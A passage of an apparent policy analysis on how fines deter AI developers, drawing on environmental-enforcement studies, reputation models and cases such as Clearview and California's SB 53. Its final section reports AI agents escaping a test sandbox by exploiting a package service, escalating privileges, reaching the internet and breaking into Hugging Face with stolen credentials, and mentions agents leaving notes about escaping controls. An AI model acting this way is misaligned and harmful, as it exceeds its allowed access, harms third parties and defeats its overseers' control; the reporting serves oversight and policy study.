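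For every three households that inspectors detected, about one more registered without a visit. In a municipality of 1,000 households, about 60 typically evaded the fee. If inspectors caught 20 of them, about seven of the other 40 would have registered. The estimate hardly changed when Rincke and Traxler left out municipalities where someone had registered in the same building as a detected household or very close to one. People seem to have heard about the inspections in conversation, without needing to see an inspector at a neighbour's door.

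The effect was also brief. Detections in one month had no measurable influence on registrations in later months, although Rincke and Traxler tested this only with a simpler method that did not account for the weather. *Compliance Behavior in Networks* (Drago, Mengel and Traxler, 2020) found that the effect of letters to suspected evaders spread in a similar way, mostly to close neighbours of the recipients.

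Companies often miss penalties reported in the press. For *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior*, Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan (2005) picked eight serious cases that the EPA had announced in the second half of 2000. In one, an executive at a Denver electroplating firm received a 12-month sentence after 56 warnings over ten years. The researchers then telephoned the person responsible for environmental compliance at each of 233 facilities in the same industries and areas.

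Only 42% of respondents recognised the case from their own industry when the interviewer described it. 89% could remember a fine against some other company, and they mostly remembered large ones. Of those who could put a figure on a fine they recalled, 43% named $1 million or more. But when asked to guess the fine for the violation in their industry's case, 68% of those who gave an estimate were too low by a factor of about ten. If these managers used the expected-penalty formula, their value for F was far too low.

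News of penalties elsewhere seems to have influenced what the facilities did. About 63% said they had at some point acted after hearing of one. Most of these had reviewed their environmental programmes, and 32% of all facilities had installed new equipment.

Shimshack and Ward assume that fines work by raising other firms' estimates of the risk of being caught and fined. If so, managers who thought that risk was higher should have been more likely to act. Thornton and colleagues found that they were not. The researchers suggested that most of these firms already intended to comply, and that a penalty elsewhere reminded them to check that their own procedures were working and reassured them that competitors who cheated would get caught.

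The survey can't show which explanation is right. Managers assessed the risk to a hypothetical violator at the time of the interview, but reported actions they had taken at any time in the past, so a manager might have acted out of fear years earlier and since relaxed. Reminders would also explain why neighbouring mills improved after a fine and then slipped back. But a formal notice of non-compliance ought to work as a reminder too, and Shimshack and Ward found that such notices had no effect. Perhaps too few other mills heard about them.

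If a fine against one firm only reminds others of the rule, it helps only those AI developers that already mean to obey. A developer that has decided to break the rule because it thinks the regulator is bluffing would obey only if the fine raised its estimate of the risk of a penalty.

*General Deterrence of Environmental Violation* surveyed 450 companies for Oregon's Department of Environmental Quality. Of these, 14% reported making changes in the previous three years because they had heard about a penalty against another firm, and 38% because they had heard about an inspection. Inspections are far more common than penalties, however. Penalties led to about three changes at other firms for each change at the penalized firm, while for inspections the ratio was about one and a half to one. These results are self-reported, in a survey for the companies' own regulator, and some companies may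 have responded to inspections because they feared a penalty would follow.

Fines against other firms may matter less to large companies. In *Motivating Management* (2005), Gunningham, Thornton and Kagan interviewed managers of chemical and electroplating plants and found that deterrence was a much greater concern at small and medium-sized firms than at large ones. The managers also attached far more importance to the overall effect of sustained inspection and enforcement than to individual penalties, and an untested regulator has no history of sustained enforcement.

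### When a fine makes rivals comply less

A penalty can also make other firms less compliant. If a regulator forces a factory to pollute less, and the factory has to cut production to do so, its competitors can sell more. This gives them a reason to run their own plants harder, which may increase their pollution. Whether a competitor becomes more or less compliant depends on whether its added fear of the regulator outweighs the extra profit it could make.

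*Enforcement Spillovers* (Evans, Gilpatric and Shimshack, 2017) separated the two effects by examining how plants responded to fines in other states. Georgia's regulator doesn't oversee a paper mill in Alabama, so the mill's managers should learn little about their own risk from a fine in Georgia. But their mill may compete with the fined mill for customers. The study used monthly discharges of suspended solids from 415 plants in the paper, chemical, oil-refining and steel industries between 1998 and 2006.

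The table shows the change in the year after one fine, using Evans and colleagues' preferred estimates. Discharges are in percentage points of a plant's permit limit, and the average plant discharged about 26% of its limit.

| Plants affected | Change per plant | Average number of plants | Combined change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same state, same industry | −2.6 | 10 | −26 |
| Same state, different industry | −0.8 | 22 | −17 |
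| Different state within 600 miles, same industry | +0.8 | 35 | +30 |

Plants in the same state and industry as a fined plant reduced their discharges by about 10%, while similar plants across the border increased theirs by about 3%. Because there were many more plants across the border, their increases offset about 70% of the reduction within the state. The 70% figure assumes that all plants are the same size.

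The increase across the border is less certain than the reduction within the state. In most versions of the analysis, it was significant only at the 10% level in a one-sided test. Violations across the border didn't clearly rise in the first year, so much of the extra pollution was probably legal. Evans and colleagues had no data on production, so they had to infer that competition was the cause. Two of their checks support this interpretation. Fines more than 700 miles away had no effect, and the increase was larger at companies with a single plant, which can't have moved production to a plant in another state.

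Evans and colleagues describe another way a fine could weaken compliance. A case against one firm takes up staff and money that the regulator might otherwise have used to monitor other firms. In their data, this didn't outweigh the gain in the regulator's reputation, since other plants in the same state polluted less. A small AI enforcement office might be affected more, because a long case against one developer could occupy most of its specialists. That developer's competitors could then reasonably conclude that d had fallen, even as they raised their estimate of w.

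Under the AI Act, competitors for European customers all face the same regulator, but commercial pressure could still weaken deterrence. In the example from the theory section, seeing one fine raised a developer's expected penalty to €59 million, enough to deter a violation worth €50 million. If the Commission had also ordered the fined company to withdraw its model, customers looking for a replacement might have raised the value of an early release to €65 million, and the developer would then have broken the rule. A fine alone would create much less of this temptation because the competitor's model would stay on sale.

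### From one more fine to a first fine

All these regulators had an enforcement record before the researchers began measuring. All 23 authorities in Shimshack and Ward's data took some enforcement action during the study, if only over paperwork or reporting. Thornton and colleagues interviewed managers more than 25 years after serious enforcement of American environmental law began, and warned that their results reveal little about the early stages of a regulatory programme. None of the studies measured the effect of a regulator's first fine.

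The pulp mills come closest to the situation of AI developers whose regulator has not yet fined anyone. The eight authorities that imposed fines did so about once every three years on average. If a fine's effect largely disappears within two years, many of the fines came when mills had little recent reason to expect one. The average jurisdiction also had only nine mills, which is more like a market with a few frontier developers than Minnesota's thousands of taxpayers are.

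The learning models described earlier imply that a first fine should have a larger effect than the fines in these studies, and Thornton and colleagues thought that news of penalties might matter more in a programme's early years. But a mill that read about a fine in 1992 already knew that such fines were lawful and that companies paid them. AI developers could not be sure of either until the courts had upheld a first fine.

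The pulp data also include a group of mills whose regulators almost never fined anyone. EPA regional offices oversaw 45 mills and imposed two fines for 124 violations, while state agencies oversaw 172 mills and imposed 22 fines for 299 violations. Over the nine years, mills under the EPA offices averaged 2.8 violations each, compared with 1.7 under the states. Deterrence theory predicts a difference in this direction, though the two groups of mills may have differed in many other ways. Yet even under the EPA offices, mills were in violation in fewer than 3% of months. Something other than recent fines kept most of them within their limits, perhaps habit, equipment they had already installed or the wider reputation of American environmental law. Rules for AI developers are too new to have produced much habit, equipment or reputation of this kind.

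A fine has a stronger effect on other mills than it would on other firms under the AI laws, partly because the mills reported their discharges every month. Regulators therefore saw nearly every violation, so d was close to 1. Suppose a fine raises other firms' estimate of w from 0.1 to 0.5. Their expected penalty rises by 40% of F if d is 1, but by only 12% of F if regulators detect 30% of violations.

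The mills could also comply at low cost. Shimshack and Ward note in a later paper, *Costly sanctions and the treatment of frequent violators in regulatory settings* (2018), that a plant can usually improve its compliance quickly by giving more attention to training, maintenance and daily operations. A $48,000 fine may be enough when avoiding the next violation means repairing a pump. That does not mean fines of similar size could persuade a developer to delay a major model.

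The same paper gives a regulator a further reason to accept a loss on its first case. A threat that firms believe takes little effort to maintain, because the regulator rarely has to carry it out. Suppose a regulator punishes half of the violations it knows about. If firms commit ten violations a year, it must bring five cases, but if they commit two, it needs only one, and the threat to each violator is the same. Shimshack and Ward estimated from water pollution data that an additional sanction prevented about ten times as many violations when regulators aimed it at firms that seldom broke the rules. An untested regulator that imposes a convincing first fine could therefore spend less on later enforcement, provided that developers respond by complying and it acts again before they forget.

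## Whether a reputation for enforcement carries to other agencies and countries

Shimshack and Ward found that a fine on one pulp mill made other mills under the same regulator more careful, but their study can't show whether it affected mills elsewhere. Their model assumes, "for evident reasons", that plants respond only to enforcement in their own jurisdiction. If a fine in one state had made mills across the country more careful, the comparison group would have included some of those mills, and the study would have underestimated the fine's effect.

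Companies regulated by a water agency with a long enforcement record can use that record to judge its threats. AI developers facing an untested regulator have no such record, so they may look at what other authorities have done. European data protection authorities have already fined AI companies, and the European Commission has fined technology companies for years under competition law. If those cases change what developers expect under the AI laws, there is a reputational spillover between regulators.

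### Two regulators

Suppose a developer deals with two untested regulators, A and B, and thinks each has a 30% chance of being tough. The developer also thinks the two are likely to resemble each other, with a correlation of 0.5. A correlation of 0 would mean that A's character gives no clue to B's, and a correlation of 1 that they are always the same. The chance that both are tough is then

0.3 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.195

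Even if B has done nothing, the chance that it is tough becomes 0.195/0.3, or 65%, when the developer learns that A is tough. It falls to 0.105/0.7, or 15%, when the developer learns that A is weak.

In practice the developer has to infer A's character from what A does. In the earlier example, a tough regulator fined 90% of the violations it detected and a weak one 10%. After one fine by A, the developer would put the chance that A is tough at 79% and the chance that B is tough at 55%. Its estimate of w, the chance of punishment after detection, would rise from 0.34 to 0.74 for A and to 0.54 for B. The developer with €50 million to gain complied only when w was above 0.56. If both regulators could detect violations equally well and impose equal fines, it would now obey A but still defy B, for which w is just below that threshold. If A had openly left the violation unpunished, w for B would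 have dropped to 0.24.

The correlation limits how much A's conduct can ever do for B.

| Correlation | Chance that B is tough if A is tough | Chance that B is tough if A is weak | Highest w that A's record can give B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 0.34 |
| 0.2 | 44% | 24% | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 65% | 15% | 0.62 |
| 0.8 | 86% | 6% | 0.79 |

If the correlation is below about 0.4, the developer would still break B's rules even if A fined every violator it caught for a decade. B can also quickly lose the reputation it gains from A's enforcement. If A's fine has raised the chance that B is tough to 55%, a single violation that B knowingly leaves unpunished lowers it to 12%, well below its level before A's fine.

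### What makes regulators alike

A developer has to guess how well enforcement under one law predicts enforcement under another. Of the similarities between the two, shared officials probably deserve the most weight, because willingness to punish depends on who makes the decision. If the same commissioners vote on fines under both laws, their votes under one are good evidence of how they will vote under the other.

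Shared courts and copied statutes affect what happens after a regulator decides to act. New York and Illinois adopted much of California's SB 53, so lawyers in both states could cite a California ruling on how to count violations, though it wouldn't bind their courts. The ruling would reveal very little about whether New York's attorney general wants to sue.

Joint investigations can raise the chance of detection because the agencies pool their evidence. They also make it more embarrassing for one agency to drop out while its partners continue.

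Differences in politics, budgets and legal tests limit how far a reputation for enforcement carries. One attorney general may win votes by suing a technology company, while another depends on the industry's goodwill. An agency with three specialists can't bring the kind of case that took another agency thirty. Conduct that is plainly illegal under one statute may fall outside another.

Regulators' responses can look similar at first, as they did with the chatbot Grok in January 2026. People had used Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to create sexual images of real people, including children, without their consent. Sun (2026), in *Top 10 enforcement patterns in AI regulation (July 2026 update)*, counts reactions in more than a dozen jurisdictions at almost the same time. The British government brought a new criminal offence into force immediately, California's attorney general opened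 an investigation, and the European Commission ordered the social network X to preserve its documents about Grok.

The regulators' later steps differed. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction because Grok didn't let users share content with one another in a way that would bring it under the law. Canada's privacy commissioner found that the image generator had broken privacy law. Three Brazilian authorities issued joint recommendations to X and in February judged its corrective measures insufficient.

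Almost any regulator would announce something after a scandal on this scale. A developer that inferred from the announcements that all these agencies were tough would overestimate the correlation, because the announcements don't show which agencies would carry a difficult case through to a penalty after public attention had moved on.

### When agencies share one reputation

Some companies may have a single opinion of "European regulators", say, rather than a separate estimate for each agency. The economist Jean Tirole modeled group reputations like this in *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1996), but he wrote about corrupt officials and the quality of firms' products, so applying his model to regulators is an analogy.

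In the model, employers hire agents either for a valuable task that requires trust or for a safer, less valuable one. Some agents are always honest and some always cheat. The rest are opportunists, who compare what they'd gain by cheating now with what they'd lose if later employers distrusted them. An employer may not discover that an agent has cheated before, so it also considers how agents in general behave.

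This gives opportunists a reason to behave as most of their group does. Employers trust a stranger with no known offences when most of the group is honest, so a clean record is worth protecting. If most of the group is corrupt, employers suspect that a clean record only means nobody has found anything. Honesty then brings little benefit, so opportunists cheat, which justifies the suspicion.

A 1993 version of Tirole's paper examines what follows a single bad period. Suppose the gain from cheating rises briefly and every opportunist cheats once. Those agents now have a record of cheating that employers may discover, so they have less to lose and keep cheating. New agents arrive with clean records, but employers can't tell them from the old ones. If the old agents leave slowly enough, the newcomers face suspicion for so long that they too do better by cheating. The group stays corrupt even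 after everyone who cheated at the start has gone. A short crackdown doesn't reverse this, because employers need to see several clean periods in a row before they trust anyone. Tirole presented this as a suggestive example and did not prove that corruption always spreads faster than it recedes.

If a reputation for carrying out threats works like a reputation for honesty, the early years of a set of laws are unusually important. If several agencies bluff in those years, later officials could inherit a reputation for bluffing, and one year of strict enforcement might not repair it.

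But regulators' records are easier to see than corrupt officials', because agencies publish their fines and a developer always knows which agency it is dealing with. Tirole pointed out that collective reputation would play no role if everyone could observe each member's behaviour perfectly. Neighbouring agencies' reputations therefore matter a great deal for an untested regulator but little for one with several upheld fines.

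Sharing a reputation also tempts each agency to leave expensive cases to the others. Suppose a case against a large developer would cost the agency that brings it 3 units, and winning would produce extra compliance worth 1 unit to each of five agencies. The five together would gain 2 units after costs, but the agency that brought the case would lose 2. A single agency covering the same territory would receive the full benefit of 5 and bring the case, which is an argument for giving one body the power to fine, as the EU has done for general-purpose AI models.

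The incentive to bluff has the same flaw. An agency that makes an empty threat gets whatever compliance the threat produces, but if a developer exposes the bluff, the other four agencies bear most of the damage. In Tirole's second version of the model, a firm can protect its name by dismissing workers who harm it, but independent regulators can't dismiss each other.

### The dispute over states' reputations

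Political scientists have long disagreed about a similar question, whether a government that backs down in one crisis invites challenges in others. Schelling and other Cold War writers argued that if the United States ignored a Soviet probe in one region, bolder ones would follow elsewhere.

Mercer (1996) studied three crises before the First World War, two over Morocco and one over Bosnia, and concluded that a nation's reputation is not worth fighting for. He argued that leaders attribute an adversary's retreat to circumstances but its firmness to character, so a state that backs down doesn't gain a reputation for weakness among its adversaries, although one that stands firm may gain a reputation for resolve. Leaders still worry about their own reputations, often needlessly. Appel (2013), in *America's Reputation Isn't On The Line*, quotes Mercer's example of US Secretary of State Dean Acheson,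 who was certain in 1950 that North Korea's attack on the South put America's credibility at stake.

Press (2004), in *The Credibility of Power*, reached a similar conclusion from German decisions in the 1930s. German leaders believed British and French threats while the military balance favoured the Allies and dismissed them once it favoured Germany, regardless of whether the Allies had kept earlier commitments. If developers reason the same way, they will judge an agency's threat by its current staff, evidence and political backing, and by how much the agency cares about the case. They will give little weight to its past fines and none to another agency's.

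Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015), in *Revisiting Reputation*, objected that Mercer and Press had looked for the effects of reputation at the wrong stage. They argued that past conduct works mainly by changing what others think a country cares about. By the time a crisis begins, leaders have already taken this into account and are discussing newer information, so the minutes of crisis meetings won't contain much about the past. The effect should appear earlier, in decisions about whom to challenge.

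Their example is Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands in 1982. Before the invasion, the Argentine foreign minister reasoned that Britain wouldn't fight, because it had made deals over colonial questions since the Suez crisis of 1956, most recently over Rhodesia. Britain sent a task force. The Argentine government had relied on Britain's reputation and misjudged its response. A developer that had watched a regulator settle its earlier disputes might be similarly surprised by a first fine.

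Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo tested the idea more widely, using a dataset of 2,332 military confrontations between states from 1816 to 2001, ranging from threats to wars. For every ordered pair of countries in every year, they recorded whether the first started a dispute with the second. A country received a bad-reputation score of 1 in the year after it yielded without using force, and the score fell by 0.1 each year until it reached zero.

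| Situation | Difference in the chance of a new challenge |
|---|---|
| Yielded last year, compared with not yielding in ten years | More than twice as high |
| The same, leaving out the country it had yielded to | About 60% higher |
| Yielded over territory last year, new challenge also over territory | More than 15 times as high |
| Yielded over something else, new challenge over territory | Much smaller increase, not statistically significant |
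| No military victory in ten years, compared with a victory last year | 50% higher |

The first figure adjusts for how many disputes a country had recently been in, since a country in more disputes has more chances both to yield and to be challenged. The analysis also controls for military and economic strength, alliances, distance and democracy. It can't rule out every other explanation. For example, a government in trouble at home might yield and then face challengers who had noticed the trouble directly and would have challenged it even if it hadn't yielded.

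The disagreement has since narrowed. A critic replying in War on the Rocks, an online magazine about security policy, accepted that a state's past behaviour probably influences its adversaries but denied that the United States must intervene in one country to coerce another. *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security* (2020) describes newer books as a step toward consensus that reputation matters, though much about how observers draw their conclusions is still unexplained.

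The evidence on uninvolved countries concerns one state facing several possible challengers, which corresponds to one regulator facing several firms. It is less useful for judging whether one regulator's conduct affects another's credibility, as when Italy's conduct affects California. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo didn't measure the equivalent effect among states, such as whether a British retreat damaged France's credibility.

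They also found no detectable difference between countries where the leader who had yielded was still in office and countries where that leader had left. If agencies are similar, a new attorney general inherits more of the office's reputation than the earlier theory suggested. They found too that yielding on other matters did little to invite territorial challenges, so a record earned under one kind of law may transfer only weakly to another, even within a single institution.

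### Clearview AI: four willing regulators and no payment

A fine affects a company only if a regulator imposes it, the courts uphold it and the company pays. The factor w in the expected penalty is therefore the product of three probabilities. If a regulator is 90% likely to impose a fine, 90% likely to win on appeal and 10% likely to collect, w is about 0.08.

The American company Clearview AI sells police forces a search engine for faces, built from pictures it collected online without asking the people in them. Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025) reports that regulators in France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands found that the company had breached the GDPR and fined it nearly €100 million in total.

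The French regulator fined Clearview €20 million in October 2022 and gave it two months to show that it had stopped collecting data on people in France without a legal basis. According to *Facial recognition* (2023), a notice on the European Data Protection Board's website, Clearview sent no proof, and the regulator added €5.2 million in April 2023. In May, a spokesperson confirmed that the company had paid none of it, according to TechCrunch's *France privacy watchdog fines Clearview again*.

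The Dutch authority followed in May 2024 with a €30.5 million fine and four orders that carried further penalties if Clearview disobeyed them, according to the EDPB's *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview*. The authority knew that the earlier fines had achieved little. Biometric Update's *Dutch data regulator fines Clearview AI* quotes it as saying that the company "does not seem to adapt its conduct" and reports that it might hold Clearview's directors personally liable.

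Italy's €20 million fine from 2022 was also unpaid in April 2025, and Clearview still had the data. Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI* reports that Guido Scorza, a member of the Italian authority, was working with the US Federal Trade Commission to formally notify the company. He hoped an American judge might then order it to cooperate, and regretted that no international convention covered such cases.

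The privacy campaign group noyb says Clearview ignored these four countries' decisions and never challenged them. In October 2025, noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria, because criminal law can reach managers personally if they travel to Europe. Noyb opposes Clearview, but remarks by French, Dutch and Italian officials support its account.

Clearview appealed only in Britain, where the information commissioner had fined it more than £7.5 million in May 2022. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the commissioner had no jurisdiction, and a higher tribunal partly reversed that ruling in October 2025 (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). The Court of Appeal heard the case in October 2026. One issue is whether British data protection law applies to a foreign company when it processes data for foreign governments' policing or security work. That law derives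 from the GDPR, so companies and regulators elsewhere in Europe could also use the judgment to support their arguments.

The two-regulator model would have predicted some of this correctly. After three authorities had fined Clearview, an observer should have expected a fourth to be willing to do so, and it was. But none of the authorities had an easy way to collect money from a company in the United States, so each unpaid fine was further evidence that the next one could go unpaid.

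Frontier developers have more to lose in Europe than Clearview, which never fully launched there. A company that sells subscriptions to European customers has revenue and contracts within regulators' reach, and the Commission can order its model off the market. Clearview is a better guide to how a developer might behave if it published a model's weights from abroad and sold nothing in the EU.

For companies with large European businesses, delay is the more likely problem. The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026) reports that Ireland's Data Protection Commission had levied about €4.5 billion in fines and that companies had paid barely €20 million, less than 0.5%. A court must confirm an Irish fine before it becomes payable. For a company that discounts future payments at 10% a year, a €300 million fine due in six years is equivalent to about €169 million today, unless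 interest on the fine makes up the difference.

### Italy and OpenAI

Italy's data protection authority acted against a frontier developer before any of the AI-specific laws applied. Sun reports that the authority restricted ChatGPT in 2023 and fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024. In March 2026 a court annulled the fine on jurisdictional grounds, without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law.

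A developer that took the fine as proof that such penalties hold up in court would have had to change its mind when the fine was annulled 15 months later. But it shouldn't conclude that the Italian authority was bluffing, because imposing a fine shows willingness about as clearly whether or not a court upholds it. The authority remained likely to impose fines, although they were less likely to survive in court. In July 2026, four months after the annulment, it fined the chatbot company Character.AI over failures to protect children's privacy.

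The defeat should affect beliefs about other regulators to the extent that they share the defect. Another national data protection authority might face the same objection to its jurisdiction over the same company. The Commission is less exposed to that objection because the AI Act names it as the body that can fine providers of general-purpose models. An American court applying a state statute would have no reason to consider the ruling.

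The 2023 restriction also came about a year and a half before the fine. Sun describes this wider pattern under the heading "Bans move faster than fines". If developers expect regulators to use orders first, the maximum fine may be a poor measure of what they fear, at least for products that earn money every day they are on sale.

### The Commission under its other digital laws

The Commission's enforcement record should be more informative to developers about the AI Office than any other agency's, since the office is part of the Commission. The Commission decides on fines under competition law, its two laws for large online platforms and the AI Act, and the same EU courts review all of these decisions.

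The Digital Markets Act restricts how the largest platforms treat rivals and customers, and its main duties began in March 2024. The Commission imposed the first fines 13 months later, €500 million on Apple and €200 million on Meta. The Digital Services Act, which covers illegal content and other risks on platforms, began to apply to the largest of them in August 2023. The Commission imposed the first fine under it, €120 million on X, more than two years later, in December 2025. If the AI Office worked at the same pace, it would impose its first fine between September 2027 and late 2028. Several months without a fine at the start are therefore normal for the Commission and shouldn't lower estimates of w by much.

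The size of the fines is less encouraging for deterrence. The Digital Markets Act allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover, and Apple's fine was about 0.15%, or one seventieth of the maximum. The same fraction of the €300 million maximum in the earlier example would be a little over €4 million. The Commission has come much closer to the 10% ceiling in competition law. In 2018 it fined Google €4.34 billion over its Android operating system, which was about 4.5% of the group's revenue in the previous year, or about 45% of the maximum. The same share of a €300 million maximum would be about €135 million.

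With a 30% chance of detection and certain punishment, the expected penalty would be a little over €1 million on the first basis and about €40 million on the second. Neither would deter the developer with €50 million to gain. The Commission's record should therefore raise a developer's estimate of w and lower its estimate of F. A company that studied the record might be less worried than one that knew only the statutory maximum.

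In September 2024, EU courts upheld a €2.42 billion fine on Google over its shopping service, seven years after the Commission had imposed it, and annulled a €1.49 billion fine over its advertising contracts. The Commission went on fining large technology companies after that defeat. A developer could reasonably expect the Commission to keep imposing fines, but also that challenging one would take several years and have a fair chance of success.

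Like the Italian authority, the Commission can act faster when it doesn't have to settle on a fine. Sun notes that in June 2026, during an antitrust investigation, the Commission ordered Meta to restore rival AI assistants' free access to WhatsApp's business service. This is direct evidence that the Commission will interfere with a powerful company's product decisions in the AI market before it has finished a case. However, the order protected competitors, who had strong reasons to complain and supply evidence. When a developer neglects its own safety procedures, there may be nobody with similar reasons to come forward.

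AI cases also require different skills. Officials who have spent years on market shares and contracts must judge whether a company assessed a model's risks properly, and their experience with Google won't help them much. That experience should help more with simpler violations, such as refusing an information request, which look much the same under every law the Commission enforces.

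## California and other US states: the record so far

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has had more time than any other official to act on one of these threats, because his powers under SB 53 began first, in January 2026. By early December he had announced no SB 53 penalty. He had sued OpenAI, but the caption of his complaint cites two older laws instead.

### Rules that developers write for themselves

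Under SB 53, a developer chooses its own safety rules and then has to follow them. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, thinks this sets a very low minimum standard. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, quotes him describing the duty as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. A developer can also change its plan. AEI argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

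A developer that believes the threat can avoid a penalty by keeping its promises or by promising less. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Competition between the companies could explain this without SB 53. But a developer that expected Bonta to enforce its promises had a reason to weaken them, while one that did not could have left them in place and ignored them. Weaker promises are therefore poor evidence that developers disbelieve the threat.

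The first public accusation under the law came within six weeks. In early February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the company's first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, required extra safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards.

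OpenAI replied that it needed them only for a model that could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It had no definitive test of a model's independence, so it relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement.

The developer drafts the rule it must obey, and ambiguous wording helps it because an attorney general would have to persuade a court that the stricter reading is correct. Vague wording therefore lowers w, the chance of punishment after detection in the expected-penalty formula, even if the attorney general is eager to sue.

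In May OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework, the policy document that SB 53 requires. The company promised to assess each new model for four kinds of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It would assign the model a tier from one to three in every category and take the precautions set for that tier. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports the Midas Project's second accusation, that OpenAI had since released three models without any tiers: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September.

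OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, and said the newer document explains how its practices fit regulatory requirements. It had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework and given Astra the highest cybersecurity rating, "critical". But the Midas Project pointed out that the Preparedness Framework doesn't include an assessment of loss of control.

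The September accusation is easier to check than the February one, because anyone can look for the tiers in the safety reports that OpenAI published with its models. Four categories and three models make twelve tiers, which would have taken very little work to publish. A company that expected a penalty would normally obey a rule that easy to follow. OpenAI's lawyers may have concluded that the other assessments were enough. The company may also have wanted to avoid a high tier for loss of control, which could have required expensive precautions. Or it may have expected nobody to enforce the promise. Only this last explanation would mean that OpenAI thought the threat was a bluff, and outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

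In February the attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, including the new ones on AI, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. By December neither accusation had led to a penalty.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. To measure this accurately, it switched off the filters that normally stop the models from carrying out cyberattacks. It confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only link to the outside was an internal service that fetched software packages.

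In KQED's account, the models then found a previously unknown flaw in the package service, gained extra privileges and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They reasoned that Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, might have the answers to the test, and broke into its systems, partly with stolen credentials.

According to Bonta's complaint, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), about 700 AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little human direction) took part in the intrusion at Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. It detected and stopped the intrusion, and announced it on 16 July. On 21 July, OpenAI publicly identified its own models as the attackers.

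SB 53 requires a developer's framework to address autonomous cyberattacks and escapes from human control, but it did not require OpenAI to report this incident. A loss of control is reportable only if it kills or injures someone. Damage from a cyberattack is reportable only if it amounts to a catastrophe, and the exposure of five datasets falls far short of the $1 billion in damage that would qualify.

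SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls, except in tests designed to provoke such behaviour. KQED treats OpenAI's evaluation as exempt for this reason. This is debatable because OpenAI had asked the models to hack but not to escape. In any case, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that the incident fell outside the existing rules on disclosure and enforcement.

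Detection therefore depended on the victim. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation had warned of this weakness in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), arguing that SB 53 contains no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI, but nobody knows how many incidents developers have not disclosed.

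Ziosi and the Carnegie group describe SB 53 as a way to gather evidence about AI risks that can inform later policy. They say California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. In this case, the state had to subpoena that information.

### From subpoenas to a lawsuit

State attorneys general responded quickly, including some from states without a frontier AI law. On 4 August a group of them wrote to OpenAI, accusing the company of failing to confirm that its isolated test environment was actually isolated (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent* (The Next Web) reports that fifteen states demanded that OpenAI preserve every record of the break-in, including any notes an agent had left for later versions of itself about escaping the company's controls. Later that month Alabama's attorney general announced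 a subpoena (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

Florida had already sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June over ChatGPT's risks to the public, under consumer protection, negligence and nuisance law. The state sought up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Later in June, a coalition of 42 attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI about its business practices and safety, as Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI hit with sweeping probe from massive coalition* (2026) reports.

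California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in September. The Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) says his department was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law. He served an investigative subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November, less than four months after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack.

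The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group as defendants. Its caption cites a public nuisance statute and the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Neither the caption nor the introduction mentions SB 53.

Yet the introduction describes conduct close to what SB 53 forbids. Bonta alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. SB 53 allows fines for both if the policies are part of the developer's published framework and the statements concern catastrophic risk. Breaking another statute can also count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law, so a breach of SB 53 could support a case like this without being its main legal basis.

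Bonta says the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and the test environment had flaws. He also alleges that in the preceding weeks OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. The company told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua.

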